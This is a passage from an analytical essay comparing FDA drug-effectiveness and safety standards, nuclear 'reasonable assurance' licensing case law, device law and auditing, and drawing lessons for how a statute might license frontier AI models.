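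The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this approach in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973). Hynson had sold a drug called Lutrexin since before 1962. The FDA withdrew the drug's approval without a hearing because it thought the company had offered no adequate and well-controlled studies. The Court held that an agency may deny a hearing to a company whose evidence, on its face, does not meet the agency's published standards (LexPlug, *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. Case Brief*). Doctors' sincere belief in a drug could not replace controlled studies. But most of the justices thought Hynson had submitted enough to deserve a hearing.

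Lutrexin was one of thousands of drugs the FDA had to reconsider, because the effectiveness requirement also applied to drugs it had cleared since 1938 on safety alone. In 1966 the agency asked the National Academy of Sciences for help. The Academy's panels examined about 16,500 claims for some 4,000 drugs and concluded that 70 percent of the claims lacked substantial evidence. They judged only 434 drugs effective for every use their makers claimed.

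The final results were less severe. By 1984, of 3,443 products under review, the FDA had judged 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective, with 167 still awaiting a decision. A product could stay on the market if it worked for only some of its claimed uses, and companies could drop weak claims or run new studies. So a strict evidence requirement removed almost a third of these products without ending the industry. The review took about two decades, and many unproven drugs stayed on sale in the meantime. If a legislature applied a similar rule to AI models already in use, its effect would depend heavily on whether developers could keep offering them during the review.

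### Effectiveness is not safety

In drug law, "substantial evidence" is the test for effectiveness, and safety has a separate test in the same section of the statute. People often conflate the two. Eyewire's *FDA Officially Shifts to One Trial Standard for New Drug Approvals*, a trade news report, refers to the FDA's standard for "substantial evidence" of "safety and efficacy". Proposals for an "FDA for AI" can also conflate them. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), for example, proposed keeping certain algorithms off the market until trials had proved their safety and efficacy.

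Legislators who worry about catastrophic harm have little reason to block a model for writing poor essays. A developer could meet a drug-style effectiveness test by showing that programmers finish certain tasks faster with its model, but that would provide no evidence about whether the model also helps terrorists.

Showing that an effect exists is also statistically different from showing that it does not. Suppose 10 percent of amateurs can complete a dangerous laboratory task with the internet alone. A study with about 200 people in each group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 20 percent, at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Detecting a rise to 11 percent with the same reliability would require nearly 15,000 people in each group. A small study that finds no difference therefore cannot rule out a small increase, which could still matter if many people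 tried the task.

### From two trials to one

The 1962 definition uses the plural "investigations", which the FDA traditionally took to mean at least two. In 1997 Congress amended the law to let the FDA accept one adequate and well-controlled trial plus "confirmatory evidence". AGG's *A Guide to FDA's Evolving Interpretation* (2020) describes the amendment as confirming how the agency already read the statute. The FDA issued guidance on the single-trial option in 1998, and single trials became common, especially for cancer drugs. In 2024, 66 percent of the new molecular entities (drugs with new active ingredients) that the FDA's drug center approved relied on one trial, according to AgencyIQ figures in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*.

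In February 2026 two FDA leaders announced that one trial would be the default for drug approval. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, acknowledged the statistical argument for two. A useless drug has about a 2.5 percent chance of passing one trial by luck, but only about a 0.06 percent chance of passing two independent trials. But they argued that companies seldom test useless drugs now that they understand much better how their drugs work, and that repeating a badly designed trial does not fix it. They also cited estimates that each large trial costs between $30 million and $150 million.

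The strength of their argument depends on how many of the drugs that reach this stage work. If one in ten works, and a trial detects 90 percent of those that do, a fifth of the drugs that pass a single trial are useless. With two trials, the figure is under 1 percent. If half the drugs work, fewer than 3 percent of those that pass a single trial are useless. Strong confirmatory evidence would reduce these numbers further. European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals* quotes Deva Puranam, an industry adviser, who feared that the policy would let outlier results pass for breakthroughs.

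The legal status of the announcement soon became uncertain. Prasad left the FDA at the end of April and Makary in May. In June the agency published a revised draft of its guidance, which treats one trial with confirmatory evidence as a routine way to meet the standard but not explicitly as the default, according to Mondaq. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wrote that two other articles by Makary and Prasad were not FDA policy (BioSpace, *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad's papers as lawmaker blasts 'shoot-from-the-hip' policymaking*). The guidance was still a draft in August, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), and FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is labeled "Not for implementation". By December, Sara Brenner had returned as acting commissioner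 (Gardner, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*, 2026).

None of these changes in 2026 altered the statute. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that the number of approvals based on one study might not rise much, but that after the announcement the FDA would have to say why it needed a second study, whereas previously a company had to argue that one was enough. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a similar potential shift of the burden in the June draft. An AI agency with a similarly broad statute could make its requirements much easier or harder to meet without new legislation.

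### What approval rates measure

The FDA looks much stricter when approval rates are counted from drugs' first human trials than when they are counted from applications. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, studied drug development from 2011 to 2020 and estimated that 7.9 percent of drugs entering their first human trials eventually won approval. Among drugs that reached the application stage, the figure was 90.6 percent. FDA researchers led by Leonard Sacks found a lower rate among 302 applications for new molecular entities between 2000 and 2012. The agency approved half on the first attempt and 73.5 percent eventually.

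At the industry group's rates, about 87 of every 1,000 drugs that enter trials reach an application and 79 win approval. The FDA turns down about 8, fewer than one in a hundred of all the failures. Neither this small share nor the 7.9 percent approval rate shows how strict the standard is. Companies know roughly what evidence the FDA will want, so they abandon most drugs that fall short before applying. Many of the abandoned drugs also do not work, are dangerous or would not sell. To judge strictness, one would need to know how many useful drugs the standard keeps off the market and how many useless ones it lets through.

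An AI licensing agency could likewise approve nine out of ten applications while developers gave up on other models before applying. Drug companies can tolerate a failure rate of about 92 percent because the industry starts many candidates. A frontier developer trains only a few flagship models, each at great expense. If it expected most of them to fail, it might stop training them, and the rule would come much closer to a ban.

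Drug companies can also legally gather the evidence they need by testing an unapproved drug on volunteers, provided the FDA does not object within 30 days of receiving their plans. An AI law could similarly let developers train a model and give it to a limited group of testers before approval. If the law required the evidence before training, developers could not gather it, because they would not yet have a model to use in a controlled study.

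### A controlled study of a general-purpose model

The closest AI equivalent to a drug trial is a randomized study of whether a model makes some harmful task easier. Researchers could also test a safeguard by randomly assigning testers to a version of the model with or without it. A claim that a safeguard reduces dangerous help is a claim about effectiveness, so drug law's methods suit it well. They are harder to apply to the broader claim that a model is safe to release, because it is difficult to choose a comparator, an endpoint and a population, and because a trial needs a fixed version of the model.

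The *comparator* is whatever researchers compare the product with. Amateurs using a new model might do much better than amateurs with a search engine, but no better than amateurs with a rival's model that anyone can download. The new model could therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on the comparator. If regulators always compared new models with the best one already available, each developer could add a little risk and still pass, and total risk could rise a lot.

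The FDA has had similar disputes with companies over whether their choice of comparison group made their data adequate. In February 2026 it refused to review Moderna's flu vaccine because the comparison group had not received the best available standard of care, though it had received an approved vaccine. A week later the FDA agreed to a review on condition that Moderna ran another study in older adults after approval, European Pharmaceutical Review reported. UniQure wanted to compare patients who received its gene therapy for Huntington's disease with people outside the study. The FDA asked instead for a new trial with a placebo group, which the company called a "drastic change" from guidance it had received in late 2024 (Tirrell, 2026, *FDA goes on offense amid surge of criticism for recent drug decisions*).

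The *endpoint* is the result a study measures. AI researchers can't use a real catastrophe as an endpoint, so they have to measure something else, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests. Drug researchers also use substitutes. Prasad and Makary note that the FDA approved the leukemia drug imatinib in 2001 on the basis of blood counts, and that later national data showed a dramatic change in deaths. No comparable record connects refusal rates or test scores to catastrophes, and compiling one would require catastrophes to happen.

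When drug trials are not feasible, the FDA may accept more evidence about how a treatment works. Its February 2026 draft guidance on treatments for very rare genetic conditions would do this without changing the statutory standard, as Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances A "Plausible Mechanism" Framework For Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026) explains. But the framework focuses on treatments that act on the well-understood biological cause of a disease. Researchers cannot yet trace most of a large model's behavior to known causes inside it, so a developer would struggle to make an equivalent argument.

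The *population* in a drug trial should resemble the patients who will take the drug for its labeled use. A general-purpose model has no such limited use. The people who matter most for critical harm may be a handful of skilled attackers among hundreds of millions of users, and they will look for whatever the testers missed. A random sample of users would probably include none of them. Expert testers can imitate the attackers, but their success rate depends on their skill and the time they have, so it does not estimate a stable quantity as a trial does when it measures how often a drug lowers blood pressure.

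Finally, the product has to stay fixed. A drug keeps the same active ingredient after approval, and its maker needs the FDA's permission for major manufacturing changes. Developers often update their models, and they can change what a model can do by connecting it to new tools. A statute could limit approval to one version with its safeguards and require a smaller follow-up study after each significant change. This would be much less useful for a model with public weights, because anyone who downloaded it could remove the safeguards the study had tested.

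## Reasonable assurance of adequate protection: nuclear licensing since 1954

Congress gave nuclear regulators much less guidance about evidence than it later gave the FDA. Under section 182a of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, a company seeking to operate a reactor must supply enough information for regulators to find that operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". Congress did not define "adequate" or specify any kind of study. It left both decisions to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulation.

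The AEC added the words "reasonable assurance" in its regulations; they do not appear in section 182a. Under those regulations, the AEC could license a reactor if it had reasonable assurance that operation would not endanger the public. "Adequate protection" is therefore the claim to be established, and "reasonable assurance" is how confident the regulator must be in it.

### A reactor near Detroit

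In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group led by the utility Detroit Edison, applied to build a new type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the center of Detroit. The reactor, later called Fermi 1, was a breeder, designed to produce about 1.2 times as much nuclear fuel as it used. The U.S. Supreme Court described a report on the reactor by the AEC's safety advisers as "at best noncommittal". The AEC still issued a construction permit that August without a public hearing, as the law then allowed. Before the plant could operate, the company would have to show reasonable assurance that its final design was safe.

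Three labor unions, including the autoworkers, opposed the permit, arguing that the reactor was "inherently unsafe" with existing technology and could explode, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Int'l Union of Elec., Radio & Mach. Workers, AFL-CIO v. United States* (1960). After long hearings, the AEC kept the permit in force. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could operate at the site without undue risk, but acknowledged that an operating license would require a stronger degree of assurance. It also found that nobody had established that such a reactor could run without a credible possibility of releasing significant amounts of radioactive material.

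The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, set the permit aside, holding that the AEC had to make the same safety finding before construction as before operation. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the decision 7–2. Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had planned a step-by-step procedure and that the AEC could leave its definitive finding until the operating license. Reactor technology was changing quickly, and engineers might solve some of the open problems while building the plant. He also gave weight to the AEC's reading of its own rules, a reading the agency had repeatedly explained to Congress.

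The unions feared that the AEC would find it hard to refuse a license once the company had spent heavily on the plant. Brennan replied that the company was building at its own risk and that the AEC had no authority to consider the investment. Even with a license, the plant could reach full power only in stages, with a public hearing at each.

Justice Douglas, joined by Justice Black, did not believe this would work. Once a company had invested millions, he wrote, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and no agency wants to be responsible for an expensive plant that can't be used. He read the Act as requiring the safety finding before construction, and called the AEC's approach "light-hearted".

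The AEC allowed Fermi 1 to begin operating at low power in 1963. On October 5, 1966, a loose metal plate blocked the flow of liquid sodium coolant to part of the core, and fuel in two of the reactor's 105 fuel assemblies partly melted. The designers had added such plates late in the project as a safety measure. Operators shut the reactor down, nobody was hurt, and no dangerous release reached the public. The plant ran again from 1970 until 1972, when the AEC declined to extend its license.

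The accident does not settle the argument between Brennan and Douglas. The AEC had wrongly expected the fuel to stay intact, but the shutdown systems and the containment building protected the public, which is what the Act required. Later cases are better evidence about the momentum Douglas described. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license for the nearly finished Byron plant in Illinois because it doubted the quality of construction. After further inspections and hearings, it approved the plant that October. At Shoreham, on Long Island, the NRC licensed a completed plant that had cost more than $5 billion. Momentum affected the licensing agency, but not state and local officials, who had other duties and voters. They would not support an evacuation plan, so the plant never operated commercially.

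An AI law could use the same two steps, with a weaker showing before training and a stronger one before release. The first finding would have to cover more than it did for Fermi 1, because a partly trained model may already be dangerous if someone steals it or its developer uses it internally, while a reactor under construction contains no fuel and can't melt down.

### Neither zero risk nor proof beyond reasonable doubt

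In the 1970s opponents of nuclear power asked the courts to read "reasonable assurance" more strictly. One group doubted the standards for emergency cooling systems and wanted the AEC to shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. The AEC refused, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, which the Environmental Law Reporter's *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975) summarizes. The D.C. Circuit (1975) quoted the AEC's explanation that society is not free of risk and that "we cannot — and do not — claim 'assurance' as an absolute".

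The D.C. Circuit gave its own reasons later that year in *Citizens for Safe Power, Inc. v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1975). The case concerned Maine Yankee, a finished plant on the coast of Maine. The two sides agreed on most of the facts. A person who spent a year at the plant's boundary would receive about as much radiation as on one round-trip flight between New York and Los Angeles. No experiment had shown whether the doses the AEC allowed were harmful. The opponents said that the AEC had to judge specifically whether this remaining risk was acceptable, and could not rely on the plant's compliance with the agency's regulations.

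The court ruled against them. "Absolute or perfect assurances are not required", Judge Christensen wrote, because neither technology nor public policy would allow such a standard. He reasoned that if the AEC had to reject this plant merely because scientists might later discover greater harm, it would also have to reject all similar projects until someone could measure the effects, "if ever". He recognized that a strict reading would amount to a ban, and he treated this as a reason to reject that reading. A judge can do this when a statute says "adequate", but it would be much harder if the statute said that a developer must exclude all risk.

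Compliance with the regulations was enough for a license unless someone showed that a particular plant posed special risks. Chief Judge Bazelon agreed with the result but worried about this arrangement, mostly because current science might be "simply wrong". It might have missed whole categories of harm or underestimated known ones many times over. Citizens' groups often could not afford the research to show this, so requiring them to produce evidence first could protect outdated regulations.

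In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, an environmental group argued that the NRC could not call a reactor safe, and so could not license it, without first determining that its waste could be disposed of permanently. A federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument in 1978. The NRC went on licensing reactors because it was reasonably confident that a disposal method would be available when needed, whereas California made such a method a condition for new plants. The United States still has no permanent repository for the waste from its power reactors.

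The D.C. Circuit case *North Anna Environmental Coalition v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1976) was about the degree of proof. Workers digging the foundations of a Virginia plant had uncovered a geological fault. NRC rules did not require a design change unless the fault was "capable". One test was whether it had moved in the past 35,000 years or repeatedly in the past 500,000. The licensing board heard twelve days of evidence. Geologists had found that the fragile weathered rock running across the fault was undisturbed and, by their most cautious estimate, more than 500,000 years old.

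The opponents argued that reasonable assurance required the company to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the fault was not capable. The D.C. Circuit rejected that reading, noting that the licensing board had equated reasonable assurance with a clear preponderance of the evidence. The stricter test might not have changed the result, because the agency's appeal board thought the rock study showed "beyond reasonable question" that the fault had not moved.

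The geologists had been right about the fault under the plant, but in August 2011 an earthquake on a different fault, about 11 miles away, shook North Anna harder at some frequencies than its designers had allowed for. Both operating reactors shut down safely, and inspectors found no significant damage to safety equipment. The plant withstood the shaking because its engineers had built in more strength than their estimates required.

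The decision also quotes the AEC's criteria for choosing reactor sites, which stated that there was too little experience to write detailed numerical standards. Until there was more, the AEC required a remote site or extra engineered safeguards to compensate for the uncertainty. An AI regulator could treat a poorly understood model similarly, for example by accepting weaker evidence of safety if the developer limited who could use the model.

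### When cost may count

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in which about half of a reactor's core melted, the NRC ordered many changes to existing plants. Utilities complained about the expense. In 1985 the agency adopted a rule that allowed it to require a new safety measure, or "backfit", only if the measure substantially increased protection and its benefits justified its cost.

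The D.C. Circuit struck down the NRC's 1985 backfit rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). It held that the NRC may not consider cost when it decides what adequate protection requires or when it enforces that level. The agency may weigh cost when it decides whether to require improvements beyond adequate protection. The NRC rewrote the rule to follow this distinction, and the same court upheld the new version in 1989.

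The Act therefore sets a minimum level of safety that a company must meet even if it can't afford to. This is stricter than Hand's formula in negligence law, because a utility cannot defend an inadequate plant by showing that the missing safeguard costs more than the expected harm. In principle, the requirement could shut down an entire industry.

In practice, the NRC decides where the minimum lies, and the 1989 decision let it do so case by case, without an objective definition of "adequate". An agency is unlikely to set a minimum that it knows would close most plants, even if it never mentions money. In the Maine Yankee case, both sides agreed that the AEC's radiation limits already reflected a judgment that nuclear power's benefits justified what the agency considered very small risks. The ban on considering cost thus applies more clearly to the agency's stated reasons than to its underlying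 choices.

### Oyster Creek and the 95 percent argument

Opponents of renewing the license for Oyster Creek, in New Jersey, later tried to attach a number to "reasonable assurance". Oyster Creek opened in 1969 and was the country's oldest operating commercial nuclear plant. In the 1980s its operator found that water had leaked into a bed of sand around the steel shell enclosing the reactor, and that the shell had rusted. It removed the sand and coated the steel with epoxy. In 2005 the operator's successor, AmerGen, asked to run the plant for another twenty years.

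The steel was originally 1.154 inches thick near the sand. AmerGen had to keep it at an average of at least 0.736 inches. The lowest average in the measurements the licensing board relied on was 0.800 inches, leaving a margin of 0.064. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2007) concluded that more rust was unlikely and that, even if it occurred, the steel would lose at most about 0.014 inches in the four years between inspections.

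Six citizens' groups argued that reasonable assurance required 95 percent statistical confidence that the shell was thick enough. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board rejected this because nothing in the regulations or earlier cases supported it, and wrote that the standard is not open to "formalistic quantification". The commissioners agreed, and held in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* (2009) that reasonable assurance is not equivalent to 95 percent confidence or any other percentage. It depends on technical judgment and compliance with the regulations, and the applicant has to prove compliance only by a preponderance of the evidence.

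Suppose, as a simplified example, that the best estimate of the average thickness is 0.800 inches, with a standard error of 0.04. The chance that the true average is above 0.736 is then about 94.5 percent. With these measurements, the plant would easily pass a preponderance test but narrowly fail a 95 percent test.

The preponderance test looks less lenient given what AmerGen had to prove. At a uniform thickness of 0.736 inches, the shell could still withstand twice the stress that engineers expected in a severe accident combining an earthquake with a flooded refueling cavity. Most of the caution came from this safety factor. Engineers can accept a modest degree of proof if the limit is far from the point of failure. AI developers can't yet build in such a margin with any precision, because nobody knows how to calculate the conditions under which a model's safeguards will fail.

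The hearing also bore out Bazelon's concern about resources. AmerGen had the final burden of proof, but its opponents first had to produce evidence for each objection. The company presented fifteen witnesses and the NRC's staff five, while the citizens' groups had one, a corrosion expert. The board discounted part of his testimony because he was not a structural engineer. One of the three judges, Anthony Baratta, agreed with the result but wanted a more cautious analysis of the shell. The commissioners responded by ordering their staff to review AmerGen's planned analysis more closely.

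The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the renewal in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). It did not discuss the 95 percent argument. It found that the agency had relied on facts in the record, and it declined to second-guess technical decisions within the agency's expertise. The Fukushima accident in Japan had happened two months before the ruling, and the court asked the parties whether it affected the case and decided that it did not. Oyster Creek's owner closed the plant in 2018, more than ten years before the renewed license was due to expire, under an agreement that spared it from building cooling towers.

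### The numerical safety goals

In a 1986 policy statement, the NRC published safety goals that put numbers on tolerable risk, but it keeps them separate from the legal finding. For an average person living within about a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes. At American death rates of the time, these goals came to yearly risks of about one in 2 million for prompt death and one in 500,000 for cancer.

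Engineers find it hard to calculate deaths directly, so the NRC also uses intermediate targets. The best known is for severe damage to a reactor's core to happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. If all of the roughly 94 American reactors were exactly at this limit, the country could expect about one such accident a century.

The NRC uses the goals mainly to decide whether its regulations are strict enough and whether further improvements are worth requiring. The legal finding still rests on the regulations and on engineering judgment, so a plant does not earn a license by meeting the goals, and missing one does not automatically make it illegal. This gives the agency flexibility but makes "adequate protection" difficult for an outsider to check.

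Neither death-rate goal covers harms such as the loss of a town. The 2011 Fukushima accident caused no prompt deaths from radiation, but it forced more than 100,000 people from their homes. An AI standard based on expected deaths would similarly leave out a cyberattack that wrecked an economy without killing anyone.

Nuclear regulators began licensing reactors long before they could estimate the probability of accidents. The first thorough estimate for American reactors, a study led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, appeared in 1975, when more than 50 power reactors were already operating. Until then the AEC had relied on backup systems, strong containment buildings and conservative design rules. A regulator can therefore find reasonable assurance without estimating the probability of disaster, but the AEC could at least list the main ways a reactor might fail and test many of the parts. Engineers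 could later estimate the probabilities because they had data on how often pumps, valves and pipes broke.

### Why the United States stopped building reactors

Nuclear power is often cited as an industry that safety regulation destroyed. In his May 2025 order reforming the NRC, President Trump noted that the government authorized 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but that only two of the reactors authorized since then had entered commercial operation. The legal phrase was the same in both periods, so it cannot by itself explain the change.

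The timing also points to other causes. Orders from American utilities fell from 41 reactors in 1973 to four in 1975 and two in 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident and the rules that followed it. Growth in electricity demand, which had been about 7 percent a year, slowed sharply after the 1973 oil crisis, just as high interest rates made slow, expensive projects harder to finance. Utilities canceled nearly half of the roughly 250 reactors they had ordered, including every one ordered after 1973.

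Regulation did add to costs. The AEC and NRC issued many new requirements in the 1970s while plants were under construction, so builders had to redo finished work and pay interest during the delay. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) attributes more than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers. Some of the extra supervision was there to satisfy inspectors, so these costs can't be cleanly separated from the cost of regulation. The paper also found that the cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

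The difference between permission and economics is clearer in a later group of projects. Between 2012 and 2018 the NRC issued combined licenses, which cover both construction and operation, for 14 large reactors at eight sites, including one reactor at the Fermi site in Michigan. Only the two at Vogtle, in Georgia, have been completed. They opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion in total, compared with an original estimate of about $14 billion. The owners of two others, in South Carolina, abandoned them in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. Cheap natural gas had made most of the remaining projects unattractive before work began.

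The companies behind these 14 reactors had met the legal standard and still mostly chose not to build. Regulators may still be partly responsible. A 2009 rule on aircraft impacts, for instance, led Westinghouse to redesign part of the reactor used at Vogtle, and companies that expected a long review may never have applied. The NRC seldom refuses a power reactor outright. It turned down the start-up Oklo in January 2022 because the application lacked information about possible accidents and safety systems, and the company was free to apply again. As with new drugs, a low refusal rate is weak evidence of how many projects the standard discourages.

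Frontier AI developers have stronger commercial reasons to continue than the utilities of the 1970s had. But the nuclear record shows that an agency can still slow an industry badly by changing its detailed requirements in the middle of a project, even while the statutory standard stays the same.

### The 2025 reform order

Trump's Executive Order 14300 targeted the NRC's procedures and its attitude to risk. He gave the agency 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor and told it to rewrite its regulations and issue the final versions by November 2026. He also told it to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. In June 2025 he dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

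A president can't amend the Atomic Energy Act by executive order, so the NRC must still find adequate protection before it licenses a reactor. The 1987 decision could also limit how the agency weighs the benefits of nuclear power. The agency may consider them when it sets deadlines or decides on optional improvements. If it used them to justify a level of protection that it would otherwise call inadequate, opponents could argue that it was considering cost where the decision forbids it.

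The order may change what counts as adequate protection without changing the standard's wording. Trump told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation, however small, adds a proportionate risk of cancer. If the agency dropped that model, it could allow higher doses and still find reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The dispute in the Maine Yankee case was over such low doses, and no one has settled by direct measurement whether they cause harm.

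The NRC again kept its numerical goals separate from its legal standard when it drafted Part 53, a set of licensing rules for new types of reactor. The agency's staff had written a version that made the 1986 health goals binding. In March 2024 the commissioners told them to take the goals out and let each applicant propose its own measures of overall risk. The agency would then have to judge whether each proposed measure was good enough. The version the NRC published for comment that October kept "reasonable assurance" in its licensing findings.

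In a companion order, Trump directed the Department of Energy to authorize certain test reactors without an NRC license and set a goal of having three running by July 4, 2026. The department also promotes nuclear power, so the order partly reunited promotion and regulation, which Congress had separated in 1975. A company that finds one regulator's idea of reasonable assurance too demanding may prefer to apply to the other.

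### The same words in device law and auditing

The FDA gives "reasonable assurance" a different meaning for medical devices. Since 1976, makers of the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves, have generally had to provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness before sale. Under the FDA's regulations, there is reasonable assurance that a device is safe when valid scientific evidence shows that its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks. Controlled trials are the strongest evidence, but the FDA may also accept partly controlled studies and well-documented case histories.

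A medical device can therefore be very dangerous and still meet the standard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), Justice Scalia cited a heart pump for children with failing hearts, which the FDA approved even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived, because their alternatives were worse. The NRC could not license a reactor on such reasoning. Patients who accept a risky device also receive its benefits, whereas a reactor's neighbors bear a risk mainly so that other people can have electricity. The critical harms in frontier AI bills would mostly fall on people who had not chosen to use the model, so the nuclear meaning of "reasonable assurance" is a closer match than the medical one.

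Most devices that need FDA clearance take an easier route, in which the maker shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court reported that the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on a full review and only 20 on an equivalence review. Because the full standard applies to a minority of products, its strictness alone doesn't show what most companies must do.

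In financial auditing, reasonable assurance is a high but not absolute level of confidence that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning one large enough to affect investors' decisions. To reach it, auditors test transactions, confirm balances with outsiders and examine how the company prevents errors. They then give a positive opinion that the accounts are presented fairly. A review is a cheaper engagement that provides only *limited assurance*. Accountants mostly question managers and look for odd patterns in the figures, then report that they are not aware of any material changes the accounts need.

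An AI law could use this distinction. An outside evaluator who had spent two weeks with a model might honestly report finding no dangerous capability, but this would be limited assurance. A positive opinion that the model was safe enough for release would require much more access and testing, and professional standards for deciding when the testing was sufficient. Auditors have such standards, and NRC engineers have decades of regulations. Nothing comparable existed for AI when SB 1047's drafters used the phrase "reasonable assurance".

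Auditors do not always follow professional standards. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American audit firms, reported that in 46 percent of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. It chooses many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Companies also pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be less thorough.

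Federal law applies another version of reasonable assurance to a company's internal accounting controls, which must provide "reasonable assurances" that managers have authorized its transactions. Congress defined this in 1988 as the degree of assurance that would satisfy "prudent officials in the conduct of their own affairs". That definition is close to the reasonable person of negligence law, and the company is the first to judge whether its controls meet it.

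## Demonstrated safety: food, drugs, chemicals and workplaces since 1938

Since 1938 Congress has passed several laws that require a company to show that a product is safe before selling or using it. Thousands of drugs, food ingredients and chemicals have passed such tests. But one rule about cancer was so absolute that judges would not let regulators allow substances whose risks the regulators had judged trivial.

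### The drug-safety test of 1938

In 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze and sold it as Elixir Sulfanilamide. It killed 107 people, many of them children, according to the FDA. The law did not require companies to test a drug for toxicity before selling it. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that it contained alcohol.

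Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*, the law changed the FDA's role from mainly confiscating adulterated drugs to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

The procedure was less strict than the wording. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or postponed the date, which it could do for up to 180 days after filing, so a company could start selling if the agency was too busy or too unsure to act. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed thalidomide, kept its application from taking effect by repeatedly telling the drug's American distributor that the application was incomplete, which restarted the waiting period.

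In 1962 Congress made the safety test much stronger by reversing the default, so that no new drug could go on sale until the FDA approved it. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code list additions to the grounds for refusing a drug but no change to the existing safety grounds.

Under that standard, as it appears in the U.S. Code (2020), the FDA must refuse a drug if the company has not run "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", if the results show that the drug is unsafe "or do not show that such drug is safe", or if the agency has too little information to decide. Inconclusive evidence therefore counts against the company. But the company only has to show that the drug is safe under the conditions of use on the label, not at ten times the dose, and it only has to use methods that scientists can reasonably apply, without waiting for someone to invent a better test.

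A drug can be legally safe and still cause harm. Justice Marshall explained in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979) that a drug is unsafe if its potential to kill or injure is not offset by the possibility of therapeutic benefit. The FDA can therefore approve chemotherapy drugs with side effects that would be unacceptable in a headache pill. In 2012 Congress told the agency to use a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, and specified that this did not change the criteria for approval.

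A successful trial can also miss rare harms. If a side effect kills one user in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a 74 percent chance of including no such death. If ten million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will die from the side effect. Congress dealt with this problem partly by letting the FDA withdraw its approval if new evidence, taken together with the old, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe", even if the evidence doesn't prove that the drug is dangerous. The company normally gets a hearing first, but the government can suspend approval immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

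### Food additives and "reasonable certainty"

In 1958 Congress required approval for food additives too. The FDA may not approve an additive if the data fail to establish that the proposed use will be safe. The phrase people usually associate with this law, "reasonable certainty of no harm", comes from the House committee's report on the bill. The committee explained that safety requires this level of certainty, but that the law could not demand proof beyond any possible doubt. The FDA put similar wording into its regulations.

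FDA scientists usually set the acceptable daily intake of a food additive by taking the highest daily dose that did no harm to laboratory animals and dividing it by 100. This allows a factor of ten for differences between animals and people and another factor of ten for differences among people. If rats show no ill effects at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the acceptable intake is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. If even heavy consumers would eat only 12 milligrams a day, the additive passes. The factor of 100 is a convention that lets scientists reach a decision with the animal data they can get, without proof that 30 milligrams is harmless to every person.

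Many ingredients are exempt from this test. An ingredient is not legally a food additive if qualified experts generally recognize it as safe, and for ingredients in use before 1958, that recognition can rest on experience of their common use in food. Companies have long been able to decide for themselves that an ingredient qualifies, without telling the FDA. How strict the law is in practice therefore depends partly on how many ingredients are exempt.

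### The Delaney Clause

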